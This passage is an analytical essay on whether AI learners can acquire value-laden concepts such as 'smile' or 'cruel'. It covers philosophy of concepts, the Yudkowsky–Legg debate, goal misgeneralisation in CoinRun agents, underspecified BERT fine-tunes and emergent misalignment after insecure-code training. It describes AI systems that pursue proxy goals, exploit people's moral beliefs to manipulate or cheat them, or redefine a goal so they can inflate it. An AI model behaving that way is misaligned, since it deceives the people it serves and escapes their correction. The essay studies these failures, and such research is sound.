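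So Yudkowsky's argument does not apply unchanged to data that include people's moral arguments. It still applies to new considerations, but fewer considerations are new than the photographs suggest. Writers have long discussed whether minds or bodies matter, who may decide for someone who can't speak, and whether letting a person die is the same as killing. The texts are less informative about how to weigh these considerations when they conflict. Americans with the same books and medical facts disagreed bitterly about Schiavo, and a learner that predicted every argument in the dispute would still have to choose a verdict.

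Researchers can try something like this experiment with language models trained only on old text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of historical text, filtered to exclude later knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) used a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1930. Participants tried to predict its moral verdicts on 12 questions from old opinion surveys.

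Such a model can apply moral considerations that it learned from text. But the researchers chose questions that would make sense to someone before 1930 and still matter today, which rules out any that depend on later technology. Asking the 1913 model about a patient kept alive by a machine would test Yudkowsky's claim more directly. The testers would have to decide what counts as a correct answer, and people today do not agree on one.

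### Open texture and vehicles in the park

Philosophers of language had noticed decades earlier that past use does not settle how a word applies to every new case. Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for this in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) says a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann's example was a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. The ordinary use of "cat" does not determine whether such a creature is a strange cat or a new species.

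Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People can make a vague word like "tall" more precise by fixing a height, such as 1.835 metres, but they cannot remove open texture in advance because they don't know which of the assumptions behind a word will fail. For example, it was once safe to assume that the woman who produced an egg also carried the child. When medicine separated the two roles, it was unsettled which woman the word "mother" applied to in the new cases.

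Waismann imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted an unknown radiation. If he was right, unforeseen cases can make it unclear where almost any empirical concept applies, whether or not people value what it covers. Many philosophers exempt terms like "gold" because they think science will discover their natural boundaries. A laboratory result could not settle which woman is the real mother in the same way.

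According to Shapiro and Roberts, speakers can deal with a new case by deciding it one way or the other, letting a word take on several meanings, or coining a new term such as "gestational mother". These remedies work because people can pause a conversation to sort out their words. A machine maximising a fixed goal, however, would already be acting on one of the possible boundaries.

Law is closer to Yudkowsky's problem because officials have to act on a rule's words. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Cars are in the "core" of the word "vehicle", so the rule plainly covers them, but bicycles and roller skates are in an uncertain "penumbra". *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), describes teaching by example in terms that apply equally to machine learning. A father takes off his hat as he enters a church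 and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out whether he must use the same hand, move at the same speed or put the hat under the seat. He can do so because he knows what sort of things adults consider important.

Stating the rule in words removes many of these doubts, but Hart argued that some always remain because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not fully settled their aims for the cases they don't foresee. If a child arrives with an electric toy car, the lawmakers have to decide how much quiet to give up for the child's pleasure. Their earlier decision to exclude real cars does not settle this, and in deciding they make their own aim more definite. Yudkowsky's paperclip owner may likewise have to form a preference rather than discover one.

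Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, objected to an earlier version of Hart's account, arguing that purpose matters even in the core. He asked whether Hart's rule against vehicles in the park would stop citizens from mounting a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial, even though people would ordinarily call the truck a vehicle. He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations, under which police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train and a man who has spread out a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger was asleep, but Fuller suggested that a judge could faithfully apply the law by fining the other man.

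*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes the dispute as partly about the relative importance of language and purpose. On Hart's view, a learner could rely on the word in ordinary cases and look for problems in borderline ones. If Fuller was right, problems can also arise with an object that has all the usual features of the category, as the truck does. Molecular paperclips are more like the truck than the toy car, since they have the right shape and lack only a reason for anyone to want them.

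Judges have two advantages over Yudkowsky's machine. They usually share many of the lawmakers' purposes, and they decide a case after it has arisen. Hart warned against freezing the meaning of a rule, which gives up the second advantage by settling future cases "in the dark". Hard-wiring a learned concept of "smile" as a permanent goal would also settle cases before they arise.

### Whether every category is unnatural

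In a 2012 LessWrong discussion opened by MinibearRex, torekp objected to dividing categories into natural and unnatural ones. If a natural category is one that every rational being must use, whatever its values, there may not be any. If a category is natural whenever an outsider could recognise it in principle, then all categories are natural, even "what this person would call true happiness", which can be built from two ordinary things, a person and that person's preferences.

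The objection defeats a sharp division, but torekp allowed that the argument probably needs only a difference of degree. Yudkowsky's definition is already a matter of degree, because it concerns how sensitively a boundary depends on values. Two people with very different values will agree about nearly every piece of gold, but a small difference in how they value minds and bodies could make them disagree about Schiavo. Hart's chapter gives an intermediate example, the rule against killing. He thought lawmakers can make this rule workable because few circumstances outweigh the importance of protecting life, and they can list most of the exceptions, such as self-defence. So a valued concept can have a fairly stable boundary if one value nearly always dominates.

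Recognising a category in principle also involves less than torekp's second standard may suggest. An outsider who defines "true happiness" by a person's preferences still has to find out what those preferences are, which may or may not be possible without sharing them.

### When values distort a boundary

Zack Davis, who has written several long essays on the philosophy of categories, argued in 2021 that even if boundaries depend on values, people can't draw them however they like, at least not without a downside. He said that values determine which features a person wants to predict, but once the person has chosen those features, how well a grouping predicts them depends on the world.

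He illustrated this with a number picked at random from 1 to 8. Before learning anything, the best guess is 4.5, and the average squared error is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even reduces the error only to 5, while learning whether it is above or below 4.5 reduces it to 1.25. Each answer rules out half the numbers, but the second is far more useful to someone who cares about the number's size, while the first is more useful to someone who cares only whether it is even.

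Davis then imagined a factory that sorts bleggs, which in this version contain vanadium, from red cubes called rubes, which do not. A sorting program labels each object, and other machines use the label to predict its colour, shape and vanadium content. The natural grouping reduces their average squared error from 13.63 to 1.38, while a contorted boundary that counts some rubes as bleggs reduces it only to 4.12. But the programmer owns a share of the supplier, which receives $2 for every object labelled a blegg and $1 for every one labelled a rube. The contorted boundary raises the supplier's average income from $1.44 to about $1.56 an object. The programmer has a reason to prefer it only because the factory's accounts department will believe the labels, and Davis called this deception.

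One reader replied that redefining a word openly deceives nobody. Davis asked whether lying would also stop being deceptive once listeners had learned to expect it. Another reader pointed out that someone who announces that "book" now includes vegan chocolate bars still lets listeners know what to expect, unlike someone who applies the word to random objects. Open redefinition therefore seems acceptable if the new rule is definite and everyone affected knows it, but neither condition holds in Davis's factory.

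Another reply was about an imaginary device that makes everyone in a house hallucinate a fireplace. If people want fireplaces only for the experience, using one word for both real fireplaces and the device would help them give instructions to an architect, and nobody would be misled. Davis accepted that this could be a good category. He wanted people to defend it by arguing that the experience is what matters, not by saying that the manufacturer would be sad if they refused to call the device a fireplace.

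By this standard, excluding the molecular smiley from "smile" is legitimate. A curve detector groups the smiley with human smiles, but a person who cares about what a face expresses attends to other features, which separate the two. The boundary may be complicated to describe in terms of shapes but simple in terms of feelings, just as the boundary of "poison" is complicated in terms of chemistry but simple in terms of human health. On Davis's account, the boundary is less arbitrary than a list of examples suggests, since a learner with the right features could find it from ordinary evidence. But he added that the relevant features can be complicated, and that an agent with different values would have no reason to single them out.

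## Whether a learner can find the boundary without sharing the values

An agent with different values has no reason of its own to care where people draw the boundary of "smile" or "cruel", but it may still have a reason to find out. People act on their moral views, so a machine that deals with people will predict them better if it knows those views. If it can learn the boundaries just by watching people and reading what they write, then a learner can find a boundary that depends on human values without sharing those values.

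A machine might succeed only partly. It might predict people's verdicts on familiar cases but fail on cases very different from any it has seen, or it might predict both and still not act on the verdicts. Philosophers were arguing about predicting verdicts on new cases well before anyone could test whether a machine can do it.

### McDowell's outsider

In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), the philosopher John McDowell doubted that a moral word always corresponds to a feature that anyone could detect, whatever their values. He was criticising a popular account that separates calling an act cruel into two parts, noticing such a feature, for example the deliberate causing of pain, and disapproving of it. On that account, an outsider who felt no disapproval could learn to detect the feature and use the word as accurately as anyone else.

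McDowell started from a principle that most moral philosophers accept, called supervenience: two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If two acts are otherwise identical, then, one cannot be cruel unless the other is too. The principle does not imply that all cruel acts have something in common besides being cruel. Someone could therefore have a long list of cruel acts, described without moral words, and see no way to continue it. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context* (2014), quotes McDowell's conclusion that seeing why the items belong together "may essentially require understanding the supervening term", here "cruel".

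McDowell's supporters have added examples. Margaret Little pointed out that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not. Simon Kirchin imagined an adult who refuses to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it. Refusing might be cruel, but it can be kind if the adult is worried about the child's teeth. If someone has just hurt the child's feelings, sharing may be kinder after all, and further facts could keep changing the verdict indefinitely.

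Philosophers call a moral concept "shapeless" if the things it covers share no similarity that can be stated without moral words. They often discuss shapelessness with "thick" concepts such as "tactful", which seem to both describe and evaluate. But Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that McDowell's remarks on shapelessness were about evaluation in general, so they apply to "good" and "wrong" too. She finds it implausible that an outsider could learn to mimic how insiders use such concepts without engaging with the insiders' evaluations.

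McDowell also drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to add 2 and continues the series correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. Every number the teacher had checked fits the pupil's rule as well as the teacher's. McDowell thought that people continue such a series alike because their training has given them the same inclinations, and that no standard outside the practice shows which continuation is right. In machine learning terms, the members of a moral practice share an inductive bias that an outsider might lack.

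On Väyrynen's reading, the outsider who fails neither has the concept nor tries to engage with the concerns behind it. A scholar who doesn't believe in a religion can still learn to predict what its followers will find blasphemous, by working out what matters to them and imagining how a new act would look to someone who cared about those things. So even if McDowell is right about the outsider, a machine might still succeed by modelling an outlook it does not hold.

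### The argument from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to McDowell and his followers in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They described someone who hears that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. The person judges it right after learning that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again after learning that many more people died as a result. Each change of judgement follows new information stated without moral words.

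People learn to make moral judgements from a finite number of examples and then judge new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued that this would be impossible if right actions had no descriptive pattern in common, since past examples would then be no guide to the next one. The pattern may be too complicated for anyone to write down, and it may allow the same consideration to count against an action in one situation and for it in another. Their argument requires only that the verdicts as a whole follow a pattern that a learner can pick up.

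The toy learner that treated all concepts alike could infer nothing about new objects from its labels. People do learn moral concepts from examples, so those concepts must have a pattern relative to whatever features and biases people bring to the task.

A follower of McDowell can accept this and still deny that an outsider could find the pattern. Children learn "cruel" with the help of sympathy, fear and shame, which make some similarities between acts stand out and hide others. A learner without those reactions might find nothing in the same examples to generalise from. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that human brains produce these reactions in response to describable facts, so another system could in principle compute the same verdicts. But a computable pattern can be very hard to find. A good cipher follows a definite rule that a computer applies in microseconds, but someone without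 the key can study millions of its outputs and be unable to predict the next.

Väyrynen raises a different objection to McDowell's side, one that is stronger when applied to a machine learner. He argues that the difficulty of continuing a list without the relevant concept is not specific to values. Philosophers have also failed to define "horse" or "red" in other terms, and nobody can easily say what painful things have in common without using the idea of pain. In biology, removing a gene may leave an animal's development unchanged because other genes do the same job, while removing a small group of cells may disrupt it badly. A list of parts therefore does not reveal what role a structure plays.

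Väyrynen was writing about moral philosophy and drew no conclusion about machines. Image classifiers learn to recognise horses from photographs although nobody can define a horse. If a learner can acquire "horse" without a definition, the lack of one is not enough to stop it from acquiring "cruel". The comparison with "painful" is less reassuring. The people who learn that word have all felt pain, so their success doesn't show that a learner could acquire "cruel" without sharing the values behind it.

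Väyrynen also separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the meaning of "cruel" contains no definition in non-moral terms. The second is that cruel acts have no non-moral similarity, even one that long investigation might uncover. Only the second could prevent an outsider who was willing to investigate from finding the boundary, and Väyrynen found no direct argument for it in the literature. The strongest claim he found anyone openly defending was that it might be true for all anyone knows, and he replied that it might equally be false.

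### Legg and Yudkowsky on what prediction requires

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, argued in the comments on *Magical Categories* that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find these concepts. He agreed that maximising happy faces was a bad goal. But he thought intelligence requires forming deep and reliable abstractions about the world, so a superintelligence would not mistake smileys for happy people. It would fill the world with smileys only if someone had given it that goal. He said the network in the tank story failed because it learned from scratch on a few biased examples, whereas a superintelligence would have vast amounts of information from many sources.

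Yudkowsky replied that no single abstraction is the right one for a given example. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource, and a machine could use all of these categories. He also used Legg's point against Hibbard. If the machine can tell smiling faces from happiness, and Hibbard has rewarded it for smiling faces, then it will keep pursuing faces and ignore happiness.

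The two then narrowed their disagreement to the categories a machine needs for prediction. Yudkowsky accepted that some structure in the world is useful to almost any predictor. But he thought the categories people use to make decisions can cut across that structure, as "poison" cuts across the obvious ways of grouping substances.

Legg knew hemlock was poisonous from hearing how Socrates died, though he had never seen the plant or worked out its effect from its physical properties. He argued that a superintelligence could learn human ideas of right and wrong in the same way, including how they vary between people and cultures.

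Yudkowsky responded with the example of a motorcyclist he might see speeding between cars, who he would think needs a helmet. That thought does not help him predict anything, since he expects the rider to carry on without one and probably die. He has the thought because he cares whether people live, and a machine that did not care would have no use for the category "needs a helmet".

Yudkowsky agreed that the machine would model human moral reasoning accurately, but denied that its models would contain the category that people want. A machine predicting what will make people say "yes" has to count bribes, drugs, flattering lies and appeals to religious authority among the causes, along with good arguments. It has no reason to work out what people would approve of if they knew all the facts and had a thousand years to think, because the people it deals with will not be in that position.

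Legg thought a machine surrounded by people would need human morality as a category to predict their behaviour, whether it aimed to help them or to get rid of them. Soap operas, political debates and a phone call from a friend after a break-up are all full of moral judgements, and much of human behaviour makes no sense to someone who doesn't understand them.

Yudkowsky replied with the example of Bob, who believes that a locked safe contains a diamond. Anyone who wants to predict or manipulate Bob has to know what he believes, but as long as Bob cannot open the safe, his behaviour does not depend on whether the diamond is there. What is actually right, in Yudkowsky's sense, is like the diamond, because a machine can exploit people's beliefs about it without checking whether they are true. He made the same comparison with beliefs about God. Legg replied that a superintelligence might well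 investigate God, since a being that had created the universe would be about the only thing able to stop it.

The comparison with the safe is weaker when people can look inside. In 1952 a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing for a homosexual relationship, and a machine that had accurately learned the prevailing moral views would have expected most people to accept the verdict. To predict British opinion over the next sixty years, it would also have needed to model the arguments and experiences that changed people's minds. Yudkowsky allowed that moral progress would matter to the machine if it happened quickly enough. How much of human morality the machine needs therefore depends partly on how long it expects to share the world with people, which Yudkowsky thought would be a short time.

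A machine could predict opinion over centuries and still lack the distinction Yudkowsky cared about. Propaganda and evidence both change people's minds, so a predictor has to represent both. Distinguishing them may also improve its predictions, since beliefs that rest on evidence probably last longer. But prediction doesn't require it to treat one kind of change as an improvement and the other as a corruption.

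Yudkowsky also conceded that a machine could learn most of what it needed to know about morality by observing people. He thought that going from a model of their actual reasoning to an idealised version might be a short step, which programmers could take with a manageable amount of further training, but he objected that an unfriendly machine would never take that step by itself. Legg warned other readers that a machine with good models of human ethics would not necessarily adopt them as its goal. Earlier in the discussion, he had said he suspected that connecting the models to the goal would not be very hard, because engineers could open up the machine's "brain" and find the concepts there.

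Another reader doubted that the machine's makers could be sure of finding the right concept. Suppose the machine had learned a concept just like "good" except that it gave animal welfare much more weight, or much less. Its makers might not notice for a long time, and a situation that revealed the difference might not arise until after they had released the machine.

### Natural abstractions and measured agreement

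The "natural abstraction hypothesis", developed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is close to Legg's idea. Most details of a physical system affect only what is near them, and a small amount of summary information is enough to predict the system's effects further away. A litre of air, for instance, contains more than 10^22 molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough for most purposes. The hypothesis is that many kinds of learner, human or artificial, will find roughly the same summaries because the world makes them useful. Their concepts would then largely match even if nobody tried to make them match.

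One commenter in 2008 had already reasoned this way about values. The commenter wrote that "mass" is a good abstraction because it helps anyone who knows the laws of physics make predictions, and that "happiness" is a good one because it helps predict people. By this reasoning, a superintelligence would acquire both.

If the hypothesis is true, a learner is unlikely to consider most of the absurd classifications in Yudkowsky's count. But more than one concept may still fit a given set of labels. "A mouth that curves upward" and "an expression of happiness" are both useful summaries, and ordinary photographs of smiling people fit both. Yudkowsky's apple example raises the same difficulty, since a machine can have every natural concept of the apple and still not know which one a labeller meant.

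Researchers can measure whether machine and human concepts match, at least for familiar objects. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe work at Google DeepMind that used a standard test from cognitive science. People and vision models saw three pictures and picked the one that did not belong. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both reliably chose the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people chose the starfish, but most of the models chose the cat, apparently because they relied more on background colour and texture. The researchers found such disagreements in many kinds of vision model, including some trained without labels.

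The team then tried to bring the models closer to human judgement. They had millions of human odd-one-out choices from an existing collection called THINGS, but these covered only a few thousand images. Models trained directly on so few images overfitted and lost many of their earlier skills. So the researchers froze a large pretrained model and trained only a small linear adapter on top of it to match the human choices. They used this "teacher" model to generate millions of odd-one-out choices about a million other images, then retrained other models on those choices.

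The retrained models agreed with people substantially more often, including on a newly collected set of odd-one-out questions. Their representations of two dogs moved closer together, while those of an owl and a truck moved apart. They tended to be uncertain about the questions that took people a long time to answer. They also became better at learning a category from a single image and more reliable when the type of image changed.

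These results are mixed evidence for natural abstractions. Ordinary training did not lead the models to organise the world as people do, even for animals and furniture. But a linear adapter can only reweight and combine features the model already computes, so much of the information needed for human-like judgements must have been there before the adapter was trained. Training the adapter on human judgements teaches it which features to rely on, which is something like the short step Yudkowsky described. The experiments covered everyday objects on which people mostly agree, but not concepts like "cruel" or objects that no person has ever had to classify.

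### What the language models' answers show

Language models also provide evidence about moral concepts, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing and then usually adjust them to give answers that human raters prefer. In his comment criticising Yudkowsky's reliance on counting, Alex Turner also bet that a language model would judge the molecular smiley correctly. He then asked one and reported that it did.

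His test is good evidence that such a system can predict a human verdict. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases, because people had been discussing the molecular smiley online since 2006, and the model's training data may well include Yudkowsky's own answer. Legg expected something like this in 2008, when he wrote that a superintelligent machine would probably read everything about superintelligent machines, including that blog and its comments. Learning a verdict by reading is legitimate, and it is how Legg knew about hemlock. But the example was chosen as a case no learner had seen, and learners have probably seen it many times since.

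Later discussions cannot appear in the training data of models trained only on old text, like those described earlier. Testers could also write new cases after a model's training has ended and compare its answers with people's unpublished verdicts.

Turner's result also started an argument about what Yudkowsky's essay had predicted. One reader thought Yudkowsky would have expected the correct answer, because the developers had trained the model to produce answers that raters score highly, the correct answer would score highly, and the model was not powerful enough to interfere with the scoring. Another objected that "answers that people score highly" is an unnatural category of the kind the essay warned about, so if the essay was right, the model should have learned some other category and gone wrong in new situations.

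The first side replied that a system unable to work out what raters like would be incompetent, and that Yudkowsky never assumed incompetence. This is a fair account of his view of superintelligence, but it means the correct answer doesn't reveal the system's goals, because a system whose goal is to help and one whose only goal is a high score would both give it. Turner disputes that present-day training produces systems with the goal of scoring highly at all, so the two sides also disagreed about what kind of system had answered the question.

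Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, made a broader case in a 2023 post, "Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument". He argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had once seen producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as a person can as a major difficulty. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, came close to being such a function, because anyone could describe a situation to it and get a sensible moral judgement. Barnett argued that this part of the problem of controlling AI had turned out easier than they had expected, and that they should say so. He did not claim that they had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, or that the whole problem was solved.

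Yudkowsky replied that getting a concept into a machine's preferences is different from getting it into the machine's model of the world, and that he had always been talking about preferences. A machine has to represent a concept before it can prefer what the concept describes, so progress on representation helps, but in his view representation had never been the main obstacle.

Yudkowsky's 2008 text offers some support to each side. He told Legg that an unfriendly machine's models of human moral reasoning would be "highly empirically accurate", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he expected a superintelligence never to understand people. But the essay described the real problem as "transmitting category boundaries, like 'good'" that no training data could fully settle during the machine's childhood. This problem concerns what people can teach a machine while they still control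 it. A language model that makes good moral judgements while its developers can still retrain it is at least a partial counterexample to the essay's pessimism about such teaching.

The evidence probably supports at most a partial counterexample. In the essay, Yudkowsky told readers to look beyond induction on human-labelled examples, and a language model learns mostly by predicting ordinary text, which nobody has labelled as good or bad. That text also contains moral arguments, which provide a kind of evidence that labelled photographs lack. The later training on raters' scores is much closer to the method Yudkowsky criticised, but it starts from a system that already has many of the relevant concepts.

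In a debate in late 2022, some critics noted that networks could already generate convincing human faces, although nobody had been able to write down everything that makes a face look right. Katja Grace, who studies the arguments for AI risk, had used this example to suggest that human values might be learnable in the same way. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the essay had allowed for realistic faces, since it listed "a very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face" among the things people would refuse to count as a smile. Another defender conceded that Yudkowsky, like most people, had been surprised by how well the AI systems of 2022 picked up vague human concepts while remaining poor at many other tasks. This defender still doubted that the systems understood "goodness" well enough to be trusted with it, because people's values change so much on reflection that even a very intelligent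 person cannot yet say what they are.

### Knowing values and adopting them

The distinction between knowing and wanting is older than the dispute about language models. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, defended it in a 2013 post called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". The genie is a superintelligence that understands what its makers meant but has no desire to do it, because they built it to want something else. Similarly, a con artist may understand better than his victims what they would count as honest dealing, and he uses that knowledge to cheat them.

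Bensinger was responding partly to the suggestion that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would be intelligent enough to work out how to be safe. In the comments on *Magical Categories*, he argued that the first machine able to improve its own design would need to be a competent programmer, but not an expert on human values. By the time it or its successors understood those values well, they might be too powerful for anyone to change their goals. He also thought rough knowledge was not enough. He wrote that an ordinary grasp of morality gets people to the grocery store without stabbing anyone, but might not be good enough for ruling the world.

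Another commenter thought this problem came from assuming a strange design, in which a machine's goals stay fixed while everything else about it improves. Nobody would program a machine with every dictionary before letting it learn a language. Engineers could likewise build a machine that wants to be moral and let it learn what morality requires. If its goals could improve along with its knowledge, its moral reasoning should improve as fast as its understanding of physics.

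Bensinger asked how programmers who cannot say what "be moral" means would make a machine want to be moral. Giving the machine a kindly upbringing would not be enough. He quoted Yudkowsky's comparison with an animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather. The cold seems to cause the thick coat, but the animal needs more genetic machinery than if it always grew one, because it also has to sense the cold and respond to it. A child who becomes kind in a kind family similarly relies on inherited machinery that a computer lacks. A different reader pointed out that letting a machine revise its own goals freely is also dangerous. The easiest way for it to satisfy a goal like "make people happy" may be to redefine "happy" as a number that it can keep increasing.

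The comparison with language fails on motivation. Learning what English speakers would say is enough for a machine to speak English, but a machine that has learned what people would call right still needs a reason to do it. The commenter proposes to supply that reason by making "be moral" the goal, but this works only if the words refer to the intended concept.

The timing argument looks different now that developers can retrain systems that already know a good deal about human morality. They could try what Legg suggested and make one of the system's own concepts its goal. But the system will have several similar concepts, such as "what people approve of", "what people say they approve of" and "what people would approve of if they knew the facts". These agree in most ordinary situations, so examples of good behaviour may fit all of them, and the problem Yudkowsky described for smiles then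 applies to choosing among concepts the system has already learned. Developers are better placed than Hibbard was, because they have far fewer candidates to separate and can describe the differences to the system in words. But a system that can explain those differences correctly may still pursue the wrong concept, and its explanations alone would not reveal this.

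## What trained networks learn when two concepts fit the data

Researchers can find out which of two concepts a network has learned by training it on examples that fit both and testing it on cases where the two disagree. Most published experiments use material such as sentences, video games and computer code, where people can easily tell which answer is right.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrower task, in this case deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The copies all saw the same examples and differed only in the order of those examples and in the random starting values of a small classifier added on top of BERT.

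On held-out sentences from the same source as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same answer about 93% of the time. But a network can do well on such sentences in at least two ways. It can base its answer on who did what to whom, or it can label one sentence as following from another whenever the other contains all its words.

A test set called HANS separates the two rules. It includes pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words but don't imply each other. On such pairs, the copies scored from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%. Every copy scored at least 93% on HANS pairs where the word-matching rule gives the right answer, so the low scores did not come from general confusion about the unfamiliar sentences.

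No copy got more than 4% right on passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not imply that the senators helped the managers. Something that all the copies shared, whether the pretrained network, the data or the training method, must have favoured the wrong answer. Chance mattered more for sentences with swapped subjects and objects, where the order of the training examples and a few random starting values were enough to change the result.

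Later work suggests that the copies had learned two distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies form two groups, one that makes some use of grammar and one that matches words. Researchers can gradually change one copy's internal settings into those of another copy in the same group while keeping the training error low. The error rises partway through the change if the two copies belong to different groups.

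### Equal scores, different networks

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same effect in many other systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that score about equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution.

They introduce the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. Let N be the population, S the number of people who can still catch the disease, I the number infected, β the rate of transmission and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. Then

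dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D.

Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. This difference can be estimated from early case counts, but β and D can't be estimated separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. Yet if nothing interrupts the epidemic, about 30% of the population has the disease at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on which value of D the fitting procedure started from.

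They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which fixes a program's random choices. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. A larger classifier, pretrained on another image collection, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, but its copies still varied several times as much there as on ordinary ones.

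Nobody knows exactly which rules those image classifiers had learned. The competing rules are easier to identify in an experiment on pronouns, where a network has to work out which of two people "he" or "she" refers to. The test sentences contain enough information to identify the person, but a network can also rely on the person's job, for instance by linking "she" to a nurse. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The 100 resulting networks all scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. On sentences designed to reveal the shortcut, the correlation between a network's gender associations for jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

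D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such cases from those in which a shortcut improves the training score. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect things the doctors knew that the photograph does not show, so a classifier that ignored them could do worse in training, in which case training favours the unwanted rule. In an underspecified case, a network with the intended rule scores just as well, so the training score does not favour either rule.

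### An agent that runs past the coin

In reinforcement learning, what an agent learns from its rewards can act as a goal, as in Hibbard's proposal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only when it reaches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward.

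When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

The agent's success rate can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right hits many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment. Its agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the difference.

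The same kind of agent can learn the intended goal if the training levels distinguish it from the rival goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins placed anywhere in the level. Researchers have also tried to recover the coin goal without such levels, by producing both goals and asking which one people meant.

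Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. They write p_agt(τ) for the probability of the path if an agent pursuing a reward produced it, averaged over possible rewards, and p_dev(τ) for its probability if a mechanism without a goal produced it, averaged over such mechanisms. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when they moved its starting point. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

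They found similar behaviour in three other games:

| Game | Training | Changed test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | The reward is at a yellow diagonal line | The maze has a yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests earns rewards, and chests outnumber keys | Keys outnumber chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

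In the keys game, collecting keys was never a perfect substitute for opening chests, because only opened chests earned rewards in training. Similarly, when the cheese in the maze could appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Inductive bias can therefore favour a rule even when some examples count against it.

Two parts of the same agent can also learn different rules from the same experience. The CoinRun agent has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward. The first learned to move right and the second learned to value the wall at the end of the level, and neither learned to seek the coin. The reward estimate was highest beside the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent continued right and through it in all 114 trials where it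 reached the wall.

### From insecure code to general malice

Language models learn many concepts before fine-tuning, so a few thousand fine-tuning examples may fit many of those concepts at once. Jan Betley and colleagues found an example in 2025, summarised in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on code containing security flaws, and it then sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". They called this emergent misalignment.

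The training examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when someone asks for code", and a broad one, "behave badly". The two rules predict different answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. The trained model does not always follow the broad rule, since many of its answers remain harmless, and the results vary by topic. In one of Zhang and colleagues' evaluations, average harmlessness scores ranged from 73 on some questions to 99 on others.

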